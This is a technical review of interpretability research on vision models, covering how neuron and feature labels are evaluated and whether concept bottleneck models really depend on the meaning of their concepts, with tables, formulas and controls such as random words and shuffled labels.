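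$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(A_1) - \mathrm{mean}(A_0)}{\mathrm{sd}(A_0)}$$

*LINE* averaged an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does, so chance is 0.5. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the neuron's mean activations on generated and control images, here measured in standard deviations of the control activations.

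The method would fail if networks responded very differently to generated pictures than to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. Generated pictures of a class activated its neuron slightly more than real photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. The score can therefore be used to rule out labels that are completely wrong, but this check doesn't test near misses, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

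Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 hidden units from each of six networks. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
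| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT have nearly the same average AUC, at 0.89 and 0.88. INVERT has the higher AUC on four of the six networks, but it also uses AUC to choose its labels. CLIP-Dissect scores better on MAD for five of the six.

MILAN does little better than chance, partly because it often produces labels like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily turn into a picture. The score thus depends on how easy a label is to illustrate as well as on whether it is true. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be understandable anyway, but "white areas" is understandable, and it is correct for a unit that responds to white areas. The difficulty of illustrating such labels may also be why all the methods they tested scored lower in the early layers of ResNet18, where units tend to respond to simple patterns.

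FALCON scored about 0.5 in that comparison, but under unfavourable conditions. Its filters normally exclude most units from labelling, which would have left fewer than 50 to test, so Kopf and colleagues switched the filters off.

### Why narrow labels score well

Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else. About 12 percent of ImageNet's photographs show dogs. A generated dog will activate the unit more than the other 88 percent do and will tie with the dog photographs. AUC counts a tie as half, so the label "dog" scores 0.94. The label "dalmatian" also scores 0.94, because every generated dalmatian is a dog. If the unit responds even slightly more to dalmatians than to other breeds, "dalmatian" scores nearly 1 and beats the correct label. A label that is too broad scores much lower. For example, "animal" scores about 0.57 if a quarter of the pictures generated for it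 show dogs.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* traces this to the concept vector. Only the generated pictures count as showing the concept, so if the concept is "dog", the thousands of dogs among the control photographs count as lacking it. A formula that penalised responses to those photographs would penalise the correct label. Evaluations of this kind therefore use formulas that ignore such responses, and those formulas fail the missing-labels test. One remedy is to have another model judge whether each control photograph shows the concept, but this brings back that model's errors.

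The preference matters more when a method searches for the label that gets the strongest response, as *LINE* does. *DEXTER* (2025) goes further by adjusting the prompt with gradient descent. The prompt passes through CLIP's text encoder to an image generator, and the resulting picture passes through the classifier. Every step is differentiable, so the method can calculate how to change the prompt to raise the unit's activation. This objective rewards finding one very effective picture but doesn't reward covering the other things that activate the unit.

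As with the sharks in blue water, generated images can't show whether a neuron responds to skis or to snow if the generator always draws them together. To tell the two apart, someone has to think of asking for skis without snow, such as skis on sand.

### Letting a model design the tests

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave that job to a language model. Their system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, which takes images and text, to write short programs that run experiments on a unit. The programs can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and measure the unit's response to any of them.

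MAIA usually begins with the real photographs, forms a hypothesis and tests it. For a unit that seems to respond to bow ties, it can put a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or replace the bow tie in a picture with a plain shirt. If the activation falls when only the bow tie changes, the rest of the picture can't explain the fall. To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can get a description of the results from a new instance of GPT-4V that has no information about the earlier experiments.

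Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to label 100 units in each of three networks, and had human experts label a quarter of them with the same tools. GPT-4 then wrote prompts for pictures that should or shouldn't activate each unit according to its labels. A second copy of GPT-4 chose the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it worst. On pictures generated from these prompts, MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. Like CoSy, this test does little to expose labels that are too narrow.

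They also built 85 artificial neurons with known meanings by connecting an object detector to a description. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. People compared pairs of labels with the true description and preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73 percent of the time and to the expert's 53 percent of the time. These neurons are probably easier to label than real ones, because Rott Shaham and colleagues used only concepts that the detector could find.

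In a more practical test, similar to the problem of the skis, Rott Shaham and colleagues took a classifier trained on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. The test pictures paired breeds and backgrounds differently. Using only pictures with the misleading training pairings, MAIA picked 22 of the 50 most informative units, which it labelled as responding to a breed whatever the background. A new final layer built on those 22 units classified 83.7 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network. Choosing 22 units by their weights gave 75.7 percent, and choosing them at random gave 70.5 percent. MAIA's experiments must therefore have detected a real difference between the units.

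MAIA still makes mistakes that a person has to catch. It sometimes looks for evidence to support its first idea or draws conclusions from too few pictures, and its image tools don't always produce the images it requests. Replacing Stable Diffusion with a better generator, DALL-E 3, improved the labels, so the quality of the labels had been limited partly by the image tools.

The design has stayed in use longer than GPT-4V. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can reuse results from earlier experiments and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2026, Stammer and colleagues used a version of MAIA that must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

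### Counterfactual images and the choice of examples

A counterfactual image is an edited picture that differs from the original in one concept. In the workshop study *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested whether such images help a model write labels, and also tested several simpler choices. They labelled sparse features of networks that process artificial faces, microscope images of tissue and satellite images.

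GPT-4.1 wrote each label from images that did and didn't activate the feature. To score each label, GPT-4.1 then judged whether it applied to each of up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature. The score is the F1 of these judgements, and random answers would get 50 percent.

Increasing the number of examples from one to 24 raised the score on all three datasets, from 48.2 to 60.9 percent for faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 for tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 for satellite images. Most of the gain came from the first eight examples. Arranging the pictures in two grids, one of activating and one of non-activating pictures, worked better than separate pictures for faces (59.9 against 56.1 percent), but scored just under two points lower for the other two datasets. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids help with faces because the faces are aligned, so the model can compare the same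 spot in each.

Labels scored lower when the examples were the images that activated a feature most. On satellite images, they scored 65.0 percent with those examples and 71.2 percent with examples from the upper half of the feature's activations. On tissue images, the best cut-off for choosing examples was the 40th percentile. One tissue feature for unusually pale staining responded most to empty slides, which are pale but don't show what the feature usually detects.

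Meissen and colleagues make counterfactual images by taking the vector that the vision network computes for a picture and shifting it up and down along the feature's direction. A specially trained image generator then turns the two shifted vectors into pictures. The table compares these pairs with other choices of non-activating pictures. "Similar real pictures" are the real images whose vectors lie closest to the shifted ones, and the table gives results for the better of two ways of finding them.

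| Non-activating pictures | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| similar real pictures | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| counterfactual pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Counterfactual pairs performed best only for faces, where a concept is often something one can add or remove, such as glasses. One cannot remove "open water" from a satellite image of the sea and leave the rest unchanged. The benefit is uncertain even for faces, because random pictures did better than counterfactual pairs (66.9 against 64.7 percent) when the open model Qwen3-VL wrote the labels.

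Using similar real images produced worse labels than using none. Bouanani and colleagues had found that contrasting natural images improve labels, but they selected and scored them differently. Meissen and colleagues think that real images differing only in the target concept are rare, so a similar image may also show the concept or differ in something irrelevant.

Their score has the same weakness as GPT-4's simulation score for neurons in language models. A label that is too broad can still score highly, because half the test images activate the feature, no matter how rarely it responds in practice.

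### Raising a unit and asking what the model sees

A vision–language model joins an image network to a language model, so it can answer questions about pictures. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) use such a model to label sparse features without example images.

They give the model a plain white image. In a middle layer of the image network, they add the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activations $z$ at every position:

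$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, d_i$$

This is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The language model is then asked to describe the element highlighted in the image, and its answer becomes the label. A feature for branches should make the model describe branches even though the image is blank.

For comparison, the same model wrote labels from the five images that activate the feature most, with coloured heatmaps marking where the feature is active. A combined method used both those images and steering. The table shows how well each label did on a test like CoSy's, where chance is 0.5.

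| Method | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Five most activating images | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.833 |

Steering alone was the weakest method, but adding it to the images helped in every case. It can also serve as a check on labels written from images, which tended to score higher when steering independently gave similar labels.

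The labels depend on the features. When Ferrando and colleagues added random directions of the same length instead, the score fell to 0.439, compared with 0.691 for real features in the same sample of 1,000. They also measured how well a label's region in an image overlaps with the feature's. The IoU was 0.149 for random directions and 0.204 for real features, so differences of 0.01 between methods on this measure mean little.

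Larger language models wrote better labels. With the image network unchanged, scores rose steadily across the versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. But when Ferrando and colleagues gave the three models a white image without steering, the two smaller ones correctly described blank space, while the largest described a stylised bird in flight. A more capable model may express a feature's meaning better but may also describe things that aren't there, so a label from steering is worth comparing with the model's answer without steering.

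Steering can avoid confusing things that occur together. The images that most activated one feature showed birds among flowering branches. The label based on those images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the label from steering described dense, thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the overlap scores of the two methods differed most. For 125 of them in Gemma 3, the label from steering described the background and the label from images with heatmaps described an animal. This overstates how common the error is, because they selected features on which the methods disagreed. Covering the inactive parts of the images, instead of marking the active parts, cut the number to 23 without steering. Adding steering to the heatmaps cut it only to 116.

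### What activates a unit and what it does

One can ask which inputs $x$ produce a high activation $a_k(x)$ in a unit, or how the network's output changes when $a_k$ changes and everything else stays the same. CoSy and MAIA's tests on single units address the first question. Steering addresses the second, since the label comes from what later parts of the model do when the feature's activation is raised. Ferrando and colleagues scored their labels mainly by what activates the feature, so some steering labels with low scores may correctly describe the feature's effect.

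*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests separately how well labels describe what activates a feature in a language model and how the feature affects the model's output. It compares labels written from the most activating texts with labels from two methods based on the output.

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's direction $v_f$ by $W_U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token: $w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$. The highest and lowest entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses.
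- **TokenChange** fixes the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description. Neither method has to search a large collection of texts, so both take little compute. VocabProj works less well in early layers, whose effects pass through many more steps before they reach the output.

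For the input test, another language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. For the output test, the model being studied continues phrases such as "I think" while the feature is raised, and again while each of two random features is raised. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts the label fits, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

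Labels written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and labels based on the output did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined all three sources did better on both tests than those from any single basic method. On the output test, even the best labels reached only about 66 percent for features of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, and 45 to 50 percent for features inside the layers.

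A single label is sometimes not enough to describe a feature. One feature activates on texts about competition in business and finance, but increasing its activation makes the model more likely to write about war. "Business competition" describes what activates the feature, and "war" describes its effect on the output. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

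Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features and found them similar for 41 percent. For 23 percent, the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. For another 23 percent, the output label was more general, and for 13 percent, the labels had no clear connection. The researchers included only labels that had passed both tests, so these shares may not hold for features in general.

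Output labels can also help find inputs that nobody had thought of. Some sparse features seem dead because no text in the probing set activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used words suggested by the output methods to activate 62 percent of a sample of such features in the residual stream and 9 percent of those inside the layers. In most of these cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate the feature.

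In an image classifier, what activates a unit can also differ from the answer it supports. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 3 on photographs with snow and 0.2 on those without, whether or not they show skis, and its weight to the class "ski" is 2. On average, it adds 6 to the score for "ski" on a snowy photograph, but only 0.4 on a photograph of skis on grass. Testing the unit on pictures of snow without skis would lead to the label "snow", and setting its activation to zero would show that it supports the answer "ski". An engineer who knows only the label "snow" may not realise that the classifier uses snow as evidence for skis. If the engineer knows only the effect of setting the unit to zero, they may assume that it recognises skis and not expect the classifier to miss skis on grass.

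## Comparing generated concepts with random ones

Papers on concept bottleneck models usually lead with accuracy and implicitly argue that, because the classifier names the right class from concept scores alone, the concepts must capture what distinguishes the classes. A simple control can test this argument by replacing the generated concepts with random words, changing nothing else, and measuring how far the accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, the accuracy is not evidence that the generated concepts capture what distinguishes the classes.

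### How accurate the classifiers were

The accuracies themselves date from 2022 and 2023. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear probe, a single layer of weights that they trained directly on CLIP's image vectors, with no concepts in between. Over 11 datasets and six amounts of training data, LaBo averaged 74.1 percent and the probe 72.6 percent. The lead came entirely from the smallest training sets:

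| Training images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 52% | 65% | 72% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| LaBo | 63% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% | 86% |

The result with one image per class is good evidence that the generated text carries information about the classes. LaBo's initial weights already link each class to GPT-3's description of it, while the probe has to learn everything from one photograph per class. Random words couldn't give LaBo this advantage, because they aren't tied to particular classes. LaBo kept about two-thirds of its lead over the probe when Yang and colleagues picked concepts at random from GPT-3's candidates, so the advantage doesn't depend much on careful selection. But text can help without describing a visual detail, as a phrase like "scientific name is lilium columbianum" would.

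Oikarinen and colleagues compared Label-free CBM with the ordinary network it builds on, and with a version of that network whose final layer is equally sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, sparse final layer | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
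| Places365 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The concept model always scored a few points below the ordinary network, but it beat the sparse version on three datasets. These were the three datasets on which the backbone had not been trained. The backbone was CLIP's image network for the two CIFAR datasets and an ImageNet network for Places365. Its neurons were not organised around the classes being predicted, and the concept layer seems to have given the sparse final layer more useful inputs. A control is needed to tell whether the gain comes from what the concepts mean.

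### Random words next to a class name

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested an earlier method, DCLIP, that adds GPT-3's descriptions to the class name in CLIP's prompt, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". If $D_c$ is the set of descriptions for class $c$, the score of the class for an image with vector $I$ is the average similarity

$$\frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{d \in D_c} \cos(I, T_{c,d})$$

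where $T_{c,d}$ is the vector of the prompt that combines the class name with description $d$. There is no training. Over eight datasets, the descriptions raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34 to 58.56 percent.

Roth and colleagues then removed the meaning from the descriptions in two steps. First, they drew a handful of GPT-3's descriptions at random and gave every class the same ones. Accuracy was 58.16 percent, so two-thirds of the gain remained. Next, in a method they named WaffleCLIP, they used random words such as "foot loud" and random strings of characters instead. Accuracy was 58.57 percent, 0.01 points higher than with the real descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions scored slightly higher than WaffleCLIP, at 69.14 against 68.95 percent and 54.77 against 54.20 percent.

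Their explanation is that averaging does most of the work. The vector of a single prompt depends partly on accidents of wording, and an average over 30 prompts evens these out, whatever the added words are. They also tried scoring each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. If the descriptions pointed CLIP to visible features, this should have worked about as well, but accuracy fell. (Taking the maximum also rewards whichever description CLIP happens to overrate, so this test is not decisive.)

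Meaningful text helped in some cases. Naming a broad category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised plain CLIP's accuracy to 58.96 percent, more than the detailed descriptions did. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to a prompt that already had a category and random words raised accuracy from 59.47 to 60.21 percent. On a collection of textures, the descriptions added 0.8 points over plain CLIP, while random words gave no improvement.

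WaffleCLIP's prompts keep the class name, and its random words match only the 1.2 points of accuracy that generated descriptions add to that name. The result is often taken as proof that generated concepts are useless, which it doesn't show. Without the class names, the prompts would contain only random words, and accuracy would fall to chance. WaffleCLIP also has no bottleneck, unlike LaBo and Label-free CBM, which try to remove class names and learn from training images how much weight to give each concept.

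### Random words as the whole bottleneck

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a closer control in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They trained a classifier with the same basic structure as LaBo's on the 200 bird species, once with attributes from GPT-3 and once with random phrases of one to five English words.

With 512 phrases, the random ones did as well as GPT-3's. Cutting the list to 256 barely lowered their performance, but with 64 they did much worse than GPT-3's.

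Yan and colleagues used a version of CLIP that represents an image as a vector of 512 numbers, and the random phrases caught up with the generated concepts once there were also 512 phrases. They conjecture that random phrases have nearly perpendicular vectors, and that measuring an image along 512 perpendicular directions preserves everything in its vector. They also tried deliberately similar phrases, each made of one to three colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random phrases on long lists but better on short ones, where it helps that they are about birds.

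If long lists work regardless of content, a short list is a better test of whether the content matters. To find short lists that work, Yan and colleagues learned a small set of vectors that separate the classes, with a penalty for straying from the region where CLIP places text. They then replaced each vector with the nearest GPT-3 attribute. With 32 attributes, the classifier named the right bird species 60.3 percent of the time, while LaBo's selection method needed 200 to reach 60.9 percent. With 312 attributes, Yan and colleagues' method reached 65.2 percent, compared with 52.6 percent for the 312 that human experts had designed for the dataset, when CLIP scored both lists.

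The choice of phrases clearly matters here. But the search first used the class labels to find useful directions, then looked for words close to them. Separating the effect of the wording from that of the search would require running the same search over a long list of random phrases.

### Why the words need not mean anything

Linear algebra predicts the result with 512 random phrases, even if the phrases' vectors aren't perpendicular. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for concept layers with random weights.

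Let $z$ be the list of $d$ numbers that describes an image, and let $W_c$ be a matrix with one row for each of $k$ concepts, so that the concept scores are $W_c z$. Suppose an ordinary linear classifier, trained without concepts, gives the classes the scores $Wz + b$. Assume there are at least as many concepts as dimensions ($k \geq d$) and that $W_c$ has rank $d$, so two different image vectors never get the same list of concept scores.

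Then $W_c^\top W_c$ is invertible. If it sent some vector $v$ to zero, we would have $\lVert W_c v \rVert^2 = v^\top W_c^\top W_c v = 0$, so $W_c v = 0$, and because $W_c$ has rank $d$, $v$ would have to be zero. We can therefore define

$$W_c^{+} = (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W_c^{+} W_c = I$$

Now give the final layer of the concept model the weights $W_F = W W_c^{+}$. Its class scores are

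$$W_F (W_c z) + b = W W_c^{+} W_c z + b = W z + b$$

These are exactly the scores of the ordinary classifier. The argument does not depend on what the rows of $W_c$ represent. They can be random, because a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has full rank with probability 1.

For example, suppose the phrase "foot loud" has the vector (2, 1) and "Tuesday" has (1, 1), so an image with vector $(z_1, z_2)$ gets the scores $s_1 = 2z_1 + z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 + z_2$. If the ordinary classifier recognises a heron by the quantity $3z_1 - z_2$, the concept model can compute it as $4s_1 - 5s_2$. Its explanation would then be that the picture is a heron because it scores high on "foot loud" and low on "Tuesday".

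With fewer concepts than dimensions, some information is lost. Srivastava and colleagues show that for a random $W_c$, the expected squared error in reproducing a class score $w^\top z + b$ is at most

$$\lambda_{\max} \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the image vectors in the direction in which they vary most. The factor $1 - k/d$ appears because $k$ random directions capture, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. For Yan and colleagues' birds, half of the squared length is lost at 256 phrases and seven-eighths at 64. Accuracy held up at 256 all the same, probably because image vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, and because training can look for weights that make good use of whatever directions remain.

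The proof also helps to explain why the phrases about coloured wings did badly. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. If the two vectors in the example were (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the model could still recover $z_2$, but only as $100s_2 - 100s_1$. Phrases with similar vectors need very large weights that almost cancel out, and ordinary training is unlikely to find them.

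### How far the theorem reaches

The proof allows the final layer any weights at all. LaBo and Label-free CBM both restrict them, so it doesn't apply directly to either.

LaBo passes its weights through a softmax, which makes them all positive. This is a weaker restriction than it seems, because only the ranking of the classes decides the prediction. Take any weights $A_{y,c}$ for the $N$ classes, let $\bar{A}_c$ be the average weight of concept $c$ over the classes, and replace them with

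$$A'_{y,c} = \frac{1}{N} + \varepsilon \left( A_{y,c} - \bar{A}_c \right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is positive and small enough, all the new weights are positive, and each concept's weights add up to 1 over the classes, as LaBo's printed formula requires. Each class's new score is $\varepsilon$ times its old score plus an amount that is the same for every class, so the same class still scores highest. (If the softmax runs over the concepts instead, a similar adjustment works in nearly all cases where there are more concepts than dimensions.) Given enough concepts of any kind, LaBo could therefore make the same predictions as any linear classifier on CLIP's vectors that has no constant $b$.

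The softmax keeps the scores of the classes close together, and training rewards confident predictions as well as correct ones, so it may settle on quite different weights. LaBo also starts from weights based on GPT-3's descriptions. The algebra therefore shows that LaBo could do well with random words given plenty of training images, but an experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

Label-free CBM's restriction is more serious. To reproduce an arbitrary classifier on ImageNet, the final layer would generally need 2,048 nonzero weights per class, as many as the backbone has activations, but it has 25 to 35. Three of the five datasets also have too few concepts for the theorem to apply. CIFAR-10 has 128 concepts and CIFAR-100 has 824, while the backbone has 1,024 activations for each. The bird dataset has 211 concepts and 512 activations. Concepts outnumber activations only on Places365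 and ImageNet.

### Leakage and the number of effective concepts

Random concepts are an extreme case of leakage, since any class information they carry can't come from their meaning. Leakage can also occur with sensible concepts, because a score of 0.2731 for "black wings" can encode more than whether the wings are black. If crows tend to score slightly higher than ravens for some unrelated reason, the final layer can use the difference to tell them apart, and the explanation will still mention only black wings.

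Srivastava and colleagues reason that a classifier has less opportunity to do this if it may use only a few concepts for each class. They propose reporting the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. For $N$ classes and $k$ concepts,

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[ (W_F)_{y,c} \neq 0 \right]$$

They then compare models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to check easily. To reach this, they start with a very strong penalty on the weights, relax it until each class has about five nonzero weights, and delete the smallest weights if too many remain. The table shows the resulting accuracy for four concept layers, one of which consists of untrained random numbers. LaBo works only with CLIP's image network, and in this test a sparse final layer replaces its own.

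| Backbone and dataset | Random | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 68% | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 45% | 57% | 66% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18% | 24% | 53% | 60% |
| CLIP, birds | 25% | 42% | 31% | 60% |
| Network trained on ImageNet, ImageNet | 41% | – | 60% | 73% |
| Network trained on the birds, birds | 69% | – | 54% | 76% |

With CLIP as the backbone, the random layer does much worse than the best concept layers at a low NEC, so accuracy is more informative there, as Srivastava and colleagues intended. When they averaged accuracy over six values of NEC from 5 to 30, the differences shrank. On ImageNet with an ordinary backbone, for example, the random layer reached 62 percent and Label-free CBM 68 percent.

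In the last row, the classifier used five random mixtures of neurons per species and named 69 percent of the birds correctly, 15 points more than with Label-free CBM's concepts. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to tell these 200 species apart. Its activations for birds of one species lie close together, so training can find a few mixtures, among the 512 random ones, that pick out each species. A low NEC therefore doesn't prevent leakage when the backbone has already learned to separate the classes.

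VLG-CBM's high scores don't prove that its units detect the concepts they are named after, because its training labels depend on the class. If a concept is listed for only one species, its unit can learn to recognise the species as a whole, and a single weight is then enough to predict the species from that unit.

NEC also counts a short list of concepts as a long explanation if every class shares the list. Yan and colleagues' method uses every concept for every class, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts for the entire dataset. At that limit, it named 3.6 percent of the birds correctly, less than the random layer did. In Yan and colleagues' own test, 32 phrases were enough for 60 percent. A person may well find it easier to check 32 phrases shared by all 200 species than a different set of five for each.

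The measure is more clearly useful for judging explanations. People often look only at the concepts with the largest weights. Srivastava and colleagues took bird classifiers with no limit on NEC and kept only the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49 percent of Label-free CBM's predictions and 81 percent of LaBo's. So for many pictures, a list of five concepts leaves out something that decided the prediction.

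### Nonsense words and shuffled labels

Two papers from 2026 ran controls on trained concept layers instead of random ones. Tapli and colleagues built classifiers for a 100-class subset of ImageNet using lists of unrelated concepts. Accuracy was above 85 percent both with random strings such as "ukwnyhilecetox" and with vocabulary from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes", almost the same as with relevant concepts.

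These classifiers were linear throughout. The non-linear step that Tapli and colleagues recommend stops the final layer from reconstructing the backbone's activations, but the theorem can still apply one stage earlier. The concept units are trained to reproduce an image–text model's scores for each phrase, and those scores are the product of a matrix of text vectors and an image vector. If the units reproduce the scores well and there are enough phrases, the final layer can recover the image vector, even if the phrases are about Roman law. Tapli and colleagues' entropy check, which is run on a list of phrases before training, addresses this problem better because it doesn't depend on accuracy.

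Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the concepts but randomly shuffled the sets of concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a dolphin might get the labels of a bus. Each concept is still as common as before, and concepts that occurred together still do, but the labels no longer contain any information about their images. When trained on the shuffled labels, a classifier that depends on its concepts should fall to chance accuracy, which is 1 percent for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

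| Model | True concept labels | Shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Class CBM | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |

Label-free CBM did no worse with shuffled labels than with the right ones. For this model, Park shuffled CLIP's scores, which are the targets the model is trained on. The model's sparse final layer did not prevent this result, so in practice the problem also occurs in a case the theorem does not cover.

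The test does omit one of the method's safeguards. Label-free CBM normally removes units that match CLIP's scores too poorly, but Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed all the concepts. Anyone who followed the full procedure with shuffled scores would therefore have noticed a problem from the filter, though not from the accuracy.

The models that fell to chance pass on only a yes or no for each concept, so they can't carry extra information in decimal places. Park's own model also groups images by typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body, which lets a correction to one concept change the others. With true labels, it was slightly more accurate than Label-free CBM, by no more than a point, so blocking this form of leakage need not reduce accuracy. Only shuffling the labels shows that Park's model needs them and Label-free CBM does not.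 Passing the test shows that a model depends on its concept labels, which on CIFAR-100 came from CLIP, but it doesn't show that those labels are right.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

A yes-or-no concept value can also carry too much information. The usual labels for the bird data are the same for every image of a species, so a model can fill in every concept just by recognising the species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, from October 2026, examines how much of the accuracy the concepts could account for. It covers models trained on human labels, but generated concepts raise the same difficulty because they often come from class descriptions too.

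The audit starts with the attributes that an annotator recorded for each photograph. The best classifier trained on these attributes alone named 37.5 percent of the species correctly, while common concept models exceed 70 percent. A model that sees the picture could do better than 37.5 percent because the annotations are noisy and it may pick up shades of colour that a yes-or-no attribute leaves out, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

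A model's accuracy can come partly from information that bypasses its concept scores. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, use a vector for each concept but show the user only a single score. One such model classified 76.9 percent of the birds correctly, but a classifier trained on its visible scores reached 69.7 percent. The gap roughly doubled, to 15 percentage points, when the models learned from labels for individual photographs.

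Most of the extra information is in the scores themselves. The audit measured how well a simple classifier could name the species from the concept scores of models that see different amounts of the picture:

| What each concept score can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| the whole bird | 95.8% | 72% |
| one patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| one patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
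| one patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting each score to a patch of 33 pixels lowered concept accuracy by only five points but species accuracy by 29, bringing the latter close to the reference point. Much of what the scores had conveyed about the species therefore came from outside the patch. Not all of that is leakage, because a small patch also hides legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing, and the networks differ in more than patch size. A further comparison gives stronger evidence of leakage. When the 33-pixel model also learned to predict the species, its scores described the bird less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90 to 71 percent, yet they became more useful for identifying the species, with species accuracy rising from 43 to 55 percent.

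Some researchers defend leakage because no list of 112 attributes describes a bird completely, and a model limited to those attributes will miss things that matter. According to the audit, some leakage can be harmless for this reason, but one should know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

Small patches don't guarantee that a concept score comes from the right place. With the usual species-wide labels, the scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18 percent of the time, and the model tended to score wing and tail attributes from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figure for the body rose to 46 percent. In the concept embedding model, blurring the part a concept refers to lowered its score by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases.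 The audit also cites a similar result from Jeon and colleagues, in which the concept scores of label-free models kept 87 to 90 percent of their value after the region showing the concept was deleted.

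## Comparing machine annotation of concepts with expert annotation

Some image collections come with a trusted label for every concept, so researchers can check a classifier's concept scores directly instead of inferring their quality from its accuracy. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked the scores of LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM this way, and compared these models with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on the trusted labels. All the models used each dataset's own concept list, so a badly written list can't explain the differences between them.

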